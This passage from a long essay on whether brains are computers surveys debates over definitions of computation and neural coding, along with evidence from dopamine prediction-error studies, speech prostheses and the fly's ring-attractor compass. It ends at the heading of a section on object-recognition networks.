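Brette traces the confusion to the way modellers divide up their equations. A variable is a quantity that changes while the model runs, and a parameter is one that the modeller sets beforehand. Suppose a model neuron fires when its total input reaches 2, and it has two inputs, each of strength 1. It fires only if both inputs are active, so it computes "and". If the modeller raises both strengths to 2, either input is enough, so the modeller has reprogrammed the neuron to compute "or". In a brain, though,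 the strengths may rise because the two inputs have often been active together. There the strengths are variables, and nobody sets them from outside.

McCulloch and Pitts proved that a network whose synapses change with experience can be replaced by one with fixed synapses that behaves the same way. The second network uses activity circulating in loops to record what the first records in its connections. They warned that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation", since learning survives sleep, anaesthesia and coma. Real synapses do change, and the proof shows only that a theorist can describe this as a change in either connections or activity.

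Some biologists would call a system a computer even if nobody programmed it. In the section on living things in Ulmann and colleagues' article, Frank Delvigne, Alex Fedorec and Daniel Garza say a system performs "strong" computation when its parameters change according to its inputs, outputs and internal states. Brette would answer that such parameters are just variables, and I think nobody could prove either side wrong from the definitions alone.

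Brette's point about evolution is weaker than the point about the cat. Engineers sometimes produce programs by randomly changing existing ones and keeping whatever works best, so a brain that evolved without a plan could still run a program. The stronger objection is that nobody can take out the cat's program and put in another.

It is harder to deny that people can be computers. In 2022 Brette granted that an educated person may "literally and trivially" be a computer, because such a person can carry out a multiplication by following instructions. Brette withdraws this in the 2026 book, saying that neither a brain nor a person can literally be a computer. Yet the book also defines a system as programmable if a user can give it instructions that make it behave in a certain way. An experimenter who tells a volunteer to press the left key for red and the right key for green, and then asks for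 the reverse, seems to be programming the volunteer in this sense. Brette could reply that the volunteer understands the request and may refuse it, or that the instructions fix only a small part of what the volunteer does. Both points are true, but the 2022 concession still seems more accurate.

### Hardware and software

Brette takes a related argument from the neuroscientist Anthony Bell, who wrote in 1999 that a computer is dualistic by nature. Its designers keep the physical machinery from interfering with the logic of the program, so a laptop adds 2 and 2 in the same way whether it is warm or cool. According to *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023), engineers want this separation because it lets them run as many different tasks as possible on the same machine.

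Bell thought that brains have no separation between hardware and software. Calling synaptic strengths the software means treating everything else as fixed hardware, but a living cell continually rebuilds its membranes, receptors and synapses. Some engineers agree. In *The hardware is the software*, Laydevant, Wright and colleagues (2023) write that "human brains and bodies are not hardware running software", and they advise designers of brain-like chips to work with the physics of their own materials instead of copying the brain's.

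*Software in the natural world* (2024) offers a way to investigate Bell's claim. It proposes that a system runs software when it has a large-scale level of description that is causally closed, meaning that smaller-scale details don't help predict what happens next at that level. For example, if a computer is about to execute c = a + b, where a is 2 and b is 3, then c will be 5, and knowing where the electrons are doesn't improve that prediction.

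For a brain, the natural candidate for such a level is the pattern of spikes together with the strengths of the synapses. The eyeblink experiments suggest that this isn't enough. Two Purkinje cells could receive identical signals and still pause at different times, because something inside each cell depends on the interval it has learned. Adding one more quantity for each cell might fix the description. The brain would have something like software if a short list of such additions were enough, but Bell would be right if the list had to include most of the cell's chemistry.

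Analogue computers also show that the separation between program and machine comes in degrees. Ulmann and colleagues explain that a program on these machines is a pattern of connections between components that add, multiply or integrate (add up a quantity continuously over time). To solve the equation for radioactive decay, an engineer feeds an integrator's output back into its own input through a multiplier. The voltage then falls just as the radioactivity would. The machine reads no list of instructions, and the engineer changes the wiring to solve a different equation. Such a machine is programmable, as Brette requires, but its program is part of its physical arrangement.

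### A mechanism that works on representations

Maley thinks Brette, like Richards and Lillicrap, mistakes features of some computers for features of all of them. In Maley's view, we can't use the mathematical theory of computation to determine which physical objects compute, just as we can't use number theory to determine how many clouds are in a photograph. We have to decide what counts as one cloud before we can ask whether the number of clouds is prime.

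Maley starts from a feature that abacuses, slide rules and laptops share. Each has a mechanism that responds to, and changes, only the property that does the representing. Rubbing out the top half of each digit in "86" on a blackboard, leaving something like "oo", alters the representation without computing anything. Light switches and deadbolts have states and rules for moving between them, but they aren't computers because their states don't represent anything.

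In the moth that hears a bat, that property would be the firing rate of neurons in the ear. This commits Maley to predictions about the circuit that steers the moth. If the neurons fire 50 times a second when a bat is far away and 300 times when it is close, then electrically driving them at 300 in a silent room should make the moth dive. Making each spike slightly taller while keeping the rate the same should change nothing. If the moth responded to the height of the spikes and ignored their rate, the claim that this circuit computes with firing rates would be false.

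The same kind of experiment could show whether the moth's computer is analogue. If spikes worked like binary digits, losing one could change the message completely, just as changing the second digit of 01010110 to 0 turns 86 into 22. If the rate is what matters, losing one spike in 300 should make almost no difference, which is the result Maley expects. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) notes that the psychologist Kenneth Craik and others compared the brain to an analogue computer at around the time McCulloch and Pitts compared it to a digital one.

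The moth may not be a pure case, however. Each of its ears has only two cells that respond to a bat's cries, and one needs a much louder sound than the other. If the dive depends on whether the less sensitive cell fires at all, that step uses a yes-or-no signal.

Maley's criterion doesn't count everything the brain does as computing. It excludes the ways neurons feed and repair themselves, as all living cells do. The section on biology in Ulmann and colleagues' article uses a much broader criterion, under which any living system computes if it turns inputs such as temperature into outputs such as growth. By that standard, a plant that grows faster in warm weather computes, whether or not anything in it represents the temperature.

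The weak point in Maley's argument is the claim that brains contain representations. Maley supports it partly by saying that the idea is nearly orthodox in cognitive science, but Brette is attacking that orthodoxy. Both think that a computation differs from a mere transformation because its output represents something, but they disagree about whether anyone has found such a computation in a brain.

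### The same six cases

| | Could compute anything (Richards and Lillicrap) | Takes a program (Brette) | Manipulates representations (Maley) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Slide rule | No | No | Yes, in use |
| Steam governor | No | No | Only if the arms represent the speed |
| Person with a pencil | Yes | Yes in 2022, no in 2026 | Yes, if the symbols stand for something |
| Thrown ball | No | No | No |
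| Cat | Yes, if its neurons match artificial ones | No | Yes, if its brain uses representations |

All three definitions include the laptop and exclude the ball, so none of them makes everything a computer. The ball is a slightly awkward case for Maley, because a slide rule computes only when its lengths stand for numbers, and a ball thrown to plot a parabola might seem to compute too. Maley could answer that a ball in flight contains no mechanism that works on the representation.

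The slide rule shows how much of the disagreement is about words. Richards and Lillicrap don't count it as a computer because it can do only a few kinds of calculation, and Brette doesn't because nobody can program it. All three could still agree that people compute with it. Maley's definition describes what it is to compute, while the other two describe what it takes to be a general-purpose machine. A brain could meet Maley's definition and fail the other two, as the governor would if Bechtel is right about its arms.

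Whether a cat's brain fits the definitions of a computer depends on facts that nobody has settled. Richards and Lillicrap are probably right that someone could build a universal computer out of enough cat neurons, but Brette is right that this doesn't make the cat's brain one. The remaining question is what a brain can do without rewiring, and the answer seems to vary between species. A human volunteer can swap the red and green keys on request within seconds, which is probably too quick for much rewiring. The same neurons can therefore follow one rule and then another, a little as a universal machine does. A cat can also learn to reverse a rule, but only through many rewarded trials.

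How people manage this is a question for experiments, but the answer wouldn't show that they also recognise the colour red by following instructions. Whether the cat's brain and the moth's ear contain representations is also partly a factual question, but first it has to be clear what would count as finding one.

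## Do neurons encode information, or do observers read it into them?

To find representations, neuroscientists usually look for a neural code, the supposed mapping by which neural activity stands for things in the world. The basic method dates from the 1920s, when the physiologist Edgar Adrian found that the more weight he hung on a frog's muscle, the faster its sensory fibres fired. An experimenter places a fine electrode beside a neuron, varies one feature of a stimulus, and plots the neuron's average spike count against that feature. This plot is a tuning curve.

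In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that many cells in the cat's visual cortex fire strongly when the cat sees a bar at one orientation, and hardly at all when the bar is at right angles to it. Neuroscientists say that such a cell encodes orientation, which may only be a short way of describing its tuning curve, the relation between the bar's angle and the cell's firing rate. But they often add that other parts of the brain decode the spikes to work out how the bar is tilted, and a tuning curve alone doesn't support that claim about how the brain works.

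### One neuron, two amounts of information

Suppose a neuron has no noise, so the same bar always produces the same number of spikes.

| | High contrast | Low contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Upright bar | 40 spikes | 20 spikes |
| Tilted bar | 20 spikes | 10 spikes |

An experimenter who shows only high-contrast bars, half of them upright, starts with one bit of uncertainty about each bar's orientation. If a neuron fires 40 spikes for an upright bar and 20 for a tilted one, the spike count removes that uncertainty, so it carries one bit of Shannon information about orientation. If the experimenter shows only low-contrast bars, the count still carries one bit, but 20 spikes now mean the bar is upright.

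If the experimenter mixes the contrasts, so that all four bars are equally likely, the neuron fires 40 spikes a quarter of the time, 10 spikes a quarter of the time and 20 spikes half the time. A count of 40 or 10 still settles the question. A count of 20 could come from an upright bar at low contrast or a tilted bar at high contrast, which are equally likely, so a whole bit of uncertainty remains. On average, the remaining uncertainty is

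¼ × 0 + ¼ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½ bit

The count therefore reduces the uncertainty about orientation from one bit to half a bit, so it carries half a bit of information. If only one bar in ten had low contrast, a count of 20 would come from a tilted bar nine times out of ten, and the count would carry about 0.77 bits.

The neuron responds in the same way in all of these cases, so there is no single figure for the information in its response. The figure also depends on which stimuli the experimenter shows, how often each appears, and what the person reading the count already knows. An experimenter can hold the contrast fixed, but it varies when an animal looks around a wood.

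A second neuron can remove the ambiguity, though. Suppose it has the opposite preference and, depending on the contrast, fires 20 or 10 spikes for an upright bar and 40 or 20 for a tilted one. At either contrast, the first neuron fires more when the bar is upright and the second fires more when it is tilted. If the first neuron excites a third cell and the second inhibits it equally strongly, the third cell will respond only to upright bars, at either contrast. In a real brain, the bar's width, colour and position would create further ambiguities, which would take many more cells to resolve.

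### Information for whom?

Brette developed the case against neural codes in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2018), which *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed in 2019 with 27 commentaries. Among other things, Brette argues that a code depends on details of the experiment that the spike count doesn't carry, as the count of 20 depends on contrast. The example of the second neuron shows that this objection is stronger against codes in single cells than in groups of cells.

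Brette's deeper argument, made in the blog post *What is computational neuroscience?*, is that spikes are informative about a stimulus only to someone who can see both and knows how they correspond. The experimenter chose the bars, so the experimenter can look up what 40 spikes mean. The animal has only the spikes, and it could not tell from them alone if something else had caused them. Adding more cells doesn't help, because a hundred spike counts are no more meaningful than one without knowing what they correspond to.

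Brette proposes instead that perceptual systems build information from the relations between what an animal senses and what it does. For instance, when a cat tilts its head, activity shifts from cells that prefer one orientation to cells that prefer another, and it shifts back when the cat straightens up. The cat's brain could in principle pick up this regularity without being told what an upright bar is. Brette argues that such relations can't be captured by codes, because codes have no structure. For example, you can't tell from the numbers 40 and 20 that one orientation is a rotation of the other.

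A firing rate is an average that a researcher calculates over a chosen period, but a neuron receives individual spikes, each of which has some effect and is gone. Brette therefore describes spikes as timed actions in a system whose parts all affect one another, including the body and its surroundings, and thinks it is misleading to treat them as symbols that pass along a chain from stimulus to response.

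The argument about meaning is powerful against the idea that some part of the brain looks at spikes and works out what they stand for. It is weaker against a more modest idea of decoding, that neurons could use a code without knowing what it means, as cells use the genetic code. If learning links a cell that responds to upright bars with the muscles that lift a paw, the paw goes up when there is an upright bar. No part of the brain needs to compare the spikes with the bar, but the reward that guided the learning depended on whether the bar was upright.

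### Can parts of a brain have functions?

Brette had argued that only the whole organism has a function, so we can't say that one group of neurons has the function of encoding and another of decoding. In *Codes, Functions, and Causes* (2019), David Barack, a philosopher and neuroscientist, and Andrew Jaegle of the AI company DeepMind reply that biologists assign functions to parts all the time. The heart's function is to circulate blood, even though the goal this serves is the animal's survival. They add that researchers can choose to study how neurons encode things that matter to the animal's survival.

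Barack and Jaegle also think Brette confuses the form of an analysis with the form of the thing it describes. A coding analysis runs in a line from input to encoder to decoder to output, while the brain runs in loops. But a loop can consist of many one-way links, and engineers routinely approximate continuous systems with feedback by calculating many small steps in sequence.

In *Neural coding* (2019), his reply to the commentators in the same issue, Brette describes an advertisement for public transport in Greater Manchester with the slogan "Making the city work together" and a picture of three gears, each touching the other two. Gears arranged this way can't turn. If one turns clockwise, the other two must both turn anticlockwise, but they also touch each other, so they would have to turn in opposite directions. Any two of the gears would work without the third, so somebody who studied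 them in pairs would never discover the problem.

The example is good evidence that studying pairs isn't enough. But to work out that the gears jam, we took one rule about pairs, that touching gears turn in opposite directions, and applied it to each pair in turn. This is much like what Barack and Jaegle describe. Brette is right that the rule doesn't explain the jam until someone considers the whole arrangement, but the rule is still true.

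### Behaving as if

Gallistel thinks the brain must have a memory from which it can read numbers, and he defends neural codes with the example of animals that navigate by the sun. Suppose a bee has to fly south-east, which is 135 degrees clockwise from north. When the sun is due south, at 180 degrees, the bee must fly 45 degrees to the left of it. Later, when the sun is at 225 degrees, the bee must fly 90 degrees to the left of it. Gallistel concludes that the bee's brain must subtract the sun's direction from the direction of its goal, and so must encode both.

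Brette objects that the evidence is entirely behavioural. It shows that the bee acts as if it were subtracting angles, but not that its neurons hold the angles or subtract them. Belousov and colleagues exposed the same gap between behaviour and mechanism from the other direction, with a simulated catcher that planned its run but appeared to follow a simple rule. The bee's behaviour does still show that some internal state changes with the time of day, since otherwise the bee would miss the food in the afternoon. But that state might not be a separate number that the brain reads and subtracts.

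Brette also gives a case in which the search for a code misled people about the neurons themselves. People and many other mammals locate high-pitched sounds by comparing how loud they are at the two ears. Researchers found cells in the lateral superior olive, a structure in the brainstem, whose firing rate varied steadily with the difference in loudness. For decades, textbooks treated this as the code for the sound's location. In 2018 Tom Franken, Philip Joris and Philip Smith showed that researchers had mostly been recording from cells that don't send signals to other areas. Earlier researchers had missed the cells that do, because those fire only briefly when a sound comes from the side.

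This does not mean that all neural codes are fictions. Franken and colleagues corrected the mistake by recording from the cells that do send signals on, as a supporter of neural codes would also want. But a tuning curve can look just as convincing in a cell that plays little part in the function researchers assign to it.

### What AI researchers made of it

In *Is coding a relevant metaphor for building AI?* (2019), Adam Santoro, Felix Hill and four other DeepMind researchers partly agree with Brette. They say that coding is an insufficient guide for building an artificial intelligence. They point to AlphaGo, the program that defeated one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Its designers specified its goal, how its moves affect the game, how it plans and how it learns, and none of this depended on ideas about neural coding.

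They also argue that no one can list in advance the stimuli that a code is supposed to encode, because what an agent sees next depends on what it does now. A theory of how stimuli produce internal responses therefore leaves out how the agent's actions affect the stimuli.

AlphaGo shows that engineers don't have to design a code, but a trained network may still contain one. Santoro and colleagues mention networks that learned to navigate and, without being designed to, developed units resembling the brain's grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations. They say that researchers can usefully analyse such codes afterwards. They call the coding metaphor insufficient, while Brette calls it an invalid basis for theories of the brain. Santoro's co-author Timothy Lillicrap later joined Blake Richards in arguing that the brain is literally a computer, so one can consistently think that brains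 compute and that neuroscientists pay too much attention to codes.

### Clerks and forms

In reply to the commentaries, Brette argues that the picture behind neural coding is older than the computer, and calls it "a bureaucratic model of the brain". In this model, one clerk looks at an image, fills in a form headed "orientation" and passes it on. Another clerk later reads the form, applies some rules and fills in a different one, perhaps about how closely a face resembles Jennifer Aniston's. (In 2005, researchers reported a cell in a patient's brain that responded to pictures of the actress.) Reading a form doesn't change it, and how long it waits on a desk doesn't matter.

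Brains are not much like this office. A spike can't be set aside and read later, and an animal that has to catch something needs its signals at the right moment. Brette also asks what the clerk with the orientation form should do when no bar is in view, or what the clerk with the sound-location form should do when there are two sounds. Unlike an office, a neuron can't send such cases back.

Few neuroscientists who talk about codes would accept Brette's picture as a description of what they believe, and many of them study the timing of spikes. Their codes can include time, since the pattern of spikes over time may carry information that the total count does not. But his picture describes the way they talk quite well, especially when somebody writes that one area "sends" a feature to another for "further processing".

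Brette accepts more than the title of his original article might suggest. He grants that it can be sensible to treat the optic nerve as a communication channel, because signals from the whole visual field have to pass through it. He also accepts that animals act on things they are no longer sensing. A cat that hears a click lasting a ten-thousandth of a second turns its eyes towards the source after the click has ended, so it can't be adjusting its movement until the sound is equally loud in both ears. Brette is willing to call this representation if the word means a process that anticipates what the animal might do, and not a neural firing rate that something reads. Several commentators had criticised him for rejecting representations, and others for keeping them.

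### Changing the signal

The best evidence that the brain uses a signal comes from changing the signal while keeping the stimulus the same. In 1990 Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome trained monkeys to report which way a cloud of flickering dots was drifting. In a part of the visual cortex called MT, cells that prefer the same direction of motion lie close together. When the researchers passed a weak current through a cluster of cells that preferred upward motion, for example, while the monkey watched the dots, the monkey became more likely to report upward motion. The researchers could predict the direction of this shift from a tuning curve alone.

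In 1998, Ranulfo Romo and colleagues reported results from a different task, in which monkeys felt two vibrations on a fingertip and indicated whether the second was faster or slower. On some trials, the researchers replaced the second vibration with pulses of current to cells in the touch area of the cortex that normally fire in time with such vibrations. The monkeys did about as well as they did with real vibrations. The correct answer to the same pulses depended on whether the first vibration had been slow or fast, so the current can't simply have pushed the monkeys towards one response. Other parts of the brain must have compared the effect of the pulses with something that remained from the first vibration.

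The monkeys also did about equally well with regular and irregular pulses, as long as the average rate was the same. This suggests that rate mattered more than exact timing in this task. But Brette notes that researchers long treated muscle control as the standard example of a rate code, and that more recent studies have found that the timing of individual spikes matters there too.

By 2019 researchers could activate individually chosen cells with light. James Marshel, Karl Deisseroth and colleagues trained mice to distinguish gratings of two orientations, found the cells in the visual cortex that preferred each orientation, and activated small groups of them. The mice responded as if they had seen the matching grating. Once the researchers had activated enough cells, other cells with the same preference also became active, so the tuning curves predicted both what the mice did and which neurons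 became active.

A 2024 study of fruit flies by Peter Mussells Pires, Gaby Maimon and colleagues partly answers Brette's complaint about Gallistel's bee. They described one set of cells whose activity follows the direction a fly is facing and another whose activity follows the direction it is trying to go. Both connect directly to a third set, which helps to steer. When the researchers used light to activate particular cells in the second set, the flies turned and walked in a direction the researchers had chosen. The evidence that the fly compares two directions therefore comes from its neurons as well as its behaviour. The circuit seems to make the comparison through the overlap between two patterns of activity, which is very different from reading two numbers and subtracting one from the other.

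Brette did not dispute experiments of this kind when Huetz and colleagues raised them in their commentary. He replied that neural activity obviously has effects, and that the question is whether coding describes them correctly. He imagines an office with twelve employees and ten parking spaces. People who arrive early find a space, and a latecomer who starts arriving early will find one too. The boss concludes from this experiment that the problem would disappear if everybody got up earlier, but two people would still have no space.

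The parking lot example is a good warning against generalising from changes to one part of a system to changes to the whole. It doesn't undermine the narrower conclusion, because the latecomer does get a space by arriving early. Likewise, the MT experiment shows that activity in these cells affects a monkey's judgement of motion in a way that depends on their tuning. It does not show how the rest of the brain reaches the judgement, or whether the same cells would have the same effect in another task.

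### Reading speech from the brain

Engineers can now decode some brain activity well enough to restore speech. In 2024, researchers at the University of California, Davis, reported that a man who had lost intelligible speech to amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys the nerve cells that control movement, could communicate through 256 electrodes in the part of his cortex that controls speech. As he tried to speak, software turned the activity into text, using a vocabulary of 125,000 words and getting 97.5% of the words right. In 2025 the group reported a version that produced a voice almost immediately. Listeners transcribing it got nearly 60% of the words right, compared with about 4% when he spoke without the device.

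Also in 2025, a Stanford-led team decoded sentences that people with paralysis only imagined saying. At best, the software got 74% of the words right, again with a 125,000-word vocabulary.

These successes show that the recorded cells carry a great deal of information about what someone is trying to say. But the software learns the way a physiologist does. Researchers ask the participant to say known sentences and record the activity until the software has learned which activity goes with which sound. The software has access to both the activity and the sentences, just as Brette says an outside observer does. The systems that produce text also use a language model to choose likely words, so some of their accuracy comes from knowledge of English rather than from the cells.

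A signal can also be easy to decode without the body using it the way the decoder does. Brette and two of the commentators discuss the cells that set the heart's rhythm. These cells fire faster when an animal runs faster, so an observer recording them could estimate its running speed fairly well, but nobody thinks the animal learns its speed by decoding its heart.

In a harder case from the Stanford study, participants counted coloured shapes on a screen without being told to say the numbers in their heads. The software could still pick up traces of number words from the speech areas. The participants may have been using inner speech to keep count, in which case the decoded signal was part of how they did the task. Or the signal may have been a by-product of counting that happened elsewhere in the brain. A much better test would be to disrupt the signal and see whether people lose count,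 because decoding the numbers more accurately would not show which explanation is right.

Prostheses can even work with signals that did not previously encode what they now control. In 1969 Eberhard Fetz connected a single cell in a monkey's motor cortex to a meter and gave the monkey food when the needle moved far enough. The connection gave the cell's firing a new effect, and the monkey learned to use it by making the cell fire faster. This fits Brette's view that the effects of spikes matter more than what they correlate with. It also shows that a brain can learn to use an arbitrary correspondence, which is close to what Gallistel and others mean by a code.

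In ordinary perception, researchers can look for signs that an animal uses its neurons' activity, without intervening, by checking whether its mistakes follow those of the neurons. When Newsome's group had monkeys choose a direction for dots that moved at random, the monkeys were slightly more likely to choose "up" when cells preferring upward motion happened to fire more. At first this looked like evidence that the cells were influencing the choice. But in 2009 Hendrikje Nienborg and Bruce Cumming found, in a task about depth, that part of such a correlation probably arises because the animal's developing decision changes the activity of its sensory cells. A researcher who assumed that signals travel only from the eye towards the decision would have mistaken the direction of cause in this part of the correlation.

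## What has the computational approach explained, and where has it misled?

Epstein charges that the information-processing metaphor has produced "few, if any, insights" in half a century. One way to test this charge is to take computational theories that made definite claims about particular cells and see how well experiments supported them. The best-known cases concern how animals learn about rewards, keep track of which way they are facing, and recognise objects.

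### Learning from surprise

Suppose a rat has learned that food always follows a light. If food then always follows the light and a sound together, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound. The psychologist Leon Kamin discovered this effect, called blocking, in the 1960s. The sound comes before the food every time, so pairing alone can't be enough for learning. The usual explanation is that animals learn when an outcome surprises them, and the rat already expects food when it sees the light.

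In the 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto built this idea into an algorithm called temporal difference learning, which programmers later used to train a program to play backgammon at master level. The algorithm gives each moment a value, an estimate of all the reward still to come, with later rewards counting for less. At each step it calculates

error = reward + γ × (value of the next moment) − (value of the current moment)

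where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. It then changes the value of the current moment by a fraction of the error.

Suppose a light comes on, the monkey waits a moment, and then it gets a drop of juice worth 1. Let γ be 0.9, and let each error change a value by half the error. All the values start at 0, so on the first trial the only error comes with the juice, 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1, and the value of waiting rises to 0.5. On the second trial, going from the light to the wait produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, so the light gains value too. The error at the juice falls to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. After many trials the wait is worth 1 and the light 0.9. The time before the light stays at about 0, because the monkey can't tell when the light will come. The errors are then as follows.

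| | First trial | After learning | After learning, but no juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light comes on | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Wait begins | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Juice is due | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Although the algorithm did not refer to any particular cells, Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) pointed out in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* that it matched recordings from midbrain neurons that release dopamine. Wolfram Schultz's monkeys had learned to get juice by touching a lever after a small light came on. Early in training, most of the dopamine neurons fired a burst just after the juice. After several days, they fired in response to the light and no longer reacted to the juice. When a monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing fell below its normal rate at the moment when the juice should have come, more than a second after the light.

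That pause is hard for Epstein to explain. Nothing happened at that moment for the cells to respond to, so something in the brain must have kept track of the time since the light and of what was due. Epstein could say that training had changed the monkey in an orderly way, but no one could predict the pause or its timing from that.

Schultz had made most of the recordings before anyone applied the algorithm to them, so in 1997 the theory explained known facts. Later experiments tested its predictions. If the burst is the error that drives learning, causing a burst artificially when a fully expected reward arrives should undo blocking. Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues did this in rats with light in 2013, and the rats learned about the added cue. Dudhabhate and Costa describe this result in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (2026), along with others in which briefly silencing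 the neurons had the same effect as a disappointing outcome. They think the resemblance between dopamine signals and reward prediction errors is probably among the most replicated findings in neuroscience.

### Which rule do dopamine neurons follow?

Replicating the resemblance doesn't show that the brain runs Sutton and Barto's algorithm. Dudhabhate and Costa list many results that the original version can't explain. Dopamine release sometimes climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, when the error should be zero. Some dopamine neurons react when one reward replaces another of equal value. Dopamine also contributes to learning when there is no reward at all, which recalls Tolman's unfed rats. The Transmitter describes some dopamine neurons, connected to the tail of the striatum, a region below the cortex, that respond to threats and not to rewards.

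Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues proposed the most developed rival model, ANCCR, in 2022. In this model, when something important happens, an animal looks back for what came before, much as someone who feels sick after dinner thinks back to what they ate. The animal doesn't constantly update its predictions.

Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) tested the two models in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. Mice learned that water followed odour A 75% of the time. Then some of the mice began to get water on trials without any odour, while others got just as much extra water, but always after a third odour, C. In both groups, water now came on half of the trials without odour A, so A raised the chance of water by only 25 percentage points, down from 75. Only the mice that got unannounced water licked less at odour A, and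 their dopamine response to it fell much more than the other group's. The two groups should have behaved alike if the change in how much A raised the chance of water were all that mattered.

The error rule can explain this. The response to an odour depends on how much better things look after it than before it. Unannounced water makes the wait between odours more valuable, so odour A is less of an improvement. When odour C announces the extra water, the rule assigns the water's value to C, and the wait stays nearly worthless. Qian and colleagues found that ANCCR couldn't reproduce the pattern, and *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), a commentary in the same journal, took their result to vindicate the standard view.

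The error rule succeeded only with a suitable assumption about how the mouse divides up the time between trials, though. One common version of the rule predicted no change in either group, and another predicted a fall in both. The Transmitter's *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories*, an essay by one of ANCCR's proposers, argues that prediction error has become a family of models, so one model's failure never counts against the others. Qian and colleagues can partly answer this, because neural networks trained with the rule arrived at a similar division of time on their own. ANCCR's supporters also added an assumption. In January 2026, *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* suggested that mice may come to treat different odours that lead to water as the same kind of thing, which would protect odour A in the second group.

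A month later, *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) reported a result that is harder for the error rule to explain. Thirsty mice were taught that a tone led to sugar water. Mice with a minute between trials needed about 94 trials to learn, while mice with ten minutes between trials needed about nine. Total training time was practically the same, so nine out of every ten trials in the first group had made no difference. The dopamine response to the tone also appeared sooner in the second group, after about 4 trials instead of 36. The error rule can fit this if the learning rate is set ten times higher for the second group, but the rule doesn't explain why it should be higher. Burke and colleagues report that a model in which animals learn by looking back explains the result naturally.

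Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, reported evidence of how cells could calculate the error. When Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard used light to activate cells in the striatum that connect to dopamine neurons, the dopamine neurons fired a burst and were inhibited after a short delay. The delayed inhibition effectively subtracts what was happening a moment ago from what is happening now, which is roughly the difference between two values in the rule. The same response occurred in mice that had not yet learned anything. Kauê Costa, who was not involved, wanted to see whether stimulating the circuit changes the choices that mice make. Namboodiri said the results don't rule out ANCCR, which also involves subtracting one value from another.

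The finding that at least some dopamine neurons signal something like surprise about reward is secure, at least in simple tasks, but the rule behind it is in dispute. The dispute doesn't support Epstein, because both sides agree that the brain performs a calculation and disagree only about which one. He could fairly point out that computer science borrowed the idea of learning from surprise from experiments on animals. But physiologists learned from the exact rule what to measure and when.

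### A compass in the fly's brain

In the 1980s James Ranck discovered cells in rats that fire when the head points in a particular direction, wherever the rat is. One cell might fire when the rat faces north and another when it faces east. The cells keep doing this in the dark, so they can't depend only on what the rat sees.

In 1995 William Skaggs, James Knierim and colleagues proposed an explanation in which the cells can be pictured in a ring, arranged by the direction each prefers. Each cell excites its neighbours and indirectly inhibits cells further away, so one patch of the ring can stay active by itself. Theorists call such a network a ring attractor because it settles back into a single patch of activity after a small disturbance.

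Two more sets of cells move the patch. Suppose there are eight positions, 45 degrees apart, and the patch is at 90 degrees. When the animal turns clockwise, one set becomes active. Each cell in it receives signals from one position on the ring and excites the next position clockwise, so the patch moves to 135 degrees. If the animal turns back, the other set returns the patch to 90 degrees. The network therefore adds up turning speed over time. If the animal turns at 45 degrees a second for two seconds, the patch moves 90 degrees.

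The ring in the theory was a diagram, and nobody expected to find a physical ring in a rat, where neighbouring cells can prefer quite different directions. But in 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman found one in the fruit fly. They recorded from the brain of a fly as it walked on a ball surrounded by a virtual scene. A single patch of activity moved around the ellipsoid body, a doughnut-shaped structure, as the fly turned. The patch followed landmarks when there were any. In darkness it still followed the fly's turns, with growing errors, and it stayed in place when the fly stood still.

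*Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* (2017) also describes a separate population of cells that signals how fast the fly is turning and pushes the patch round the ring, much as the theory required. The same year, Sung Soo Kim, Jayaraman and colleagues used light to start a second patch elsewhere on the ring, and the original one disappeared, as it should if distant cells inhibit one another. In *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model* (2017), Kakaria and de Bivort simulated the circuit from what anatomists knew of its connections. They got ring-attractor behaviour under a wide range of settings, even with model neurons that didn't spike, as one would expect if the pattern of connections matters more than the material.

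Biologists later mapped every connection in this part of a fly's brain. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs*, which describes the map, notes that flies need this region to hold an arbitrary course as they walk or fly. The circuit varies among insects. *The head direction circuit of two insect species* compared models of the fly and locust circuits and found that both can work as ring attractors, but the fly's follows turns faster while the locust's copes better with noise.

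Theorists had wrongly assumed that a ring needs many cells to hold any direction smoothly, because a small ring would keep slipping towards a few favoured directions. The fly has only a few dozen compass cells. In 2024 Marcella Noorman, Ann Hermundstad and colleagues showed mathematically that a small ring can avoid this slipping if its connections have just the right strengths.

The evidence in mammals is less direct. In 2019 Rishidev Chaudhuri, Ila Fiete and colleagues analysed recordings from many head-direction cells in mice and found that the cells' joint activity lay on a ring of possible patterns while the mice were awake. The activity strayed from the ring in non-dreaming sleep but stayed on it in dreaming sleep, when the head isn't moving, which suggests that connections inside the brain create the ring. Nobody has yet traced those connections as biologists have in the fly.

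The compass also bears on Brette's objection that codes have no structure. A given position of the patch can mean north in one fly and south-west in another, so an observer has to calibrate each fly before reading its compass, as Brette would expect. But the relations between positions are the same in both flies, since a quarter turn always moves the patch a quarter of the way round. The fly itself doesn't need the observer's calibration. Mussells Pires, Maimon and colleagues found that other cells compare the heading with a goal, which requires only that both use the same ring.

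However, this success owes little to the comparison between brains and digital computers, because the idea of an attractor comes from the mathematics of physical systems. In *Brain computations*, a review of a textbook by the neuroscientist Xiao-Jing Wang, Panzeri (2025) describes attractors as a basic operation that recurs in working memory and decision-making, and notes that Wang treats the brain as a physical system whose states change over time. Van Gelder would recognise this description but would not call it computation.

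### Networks that learned to recognise objects

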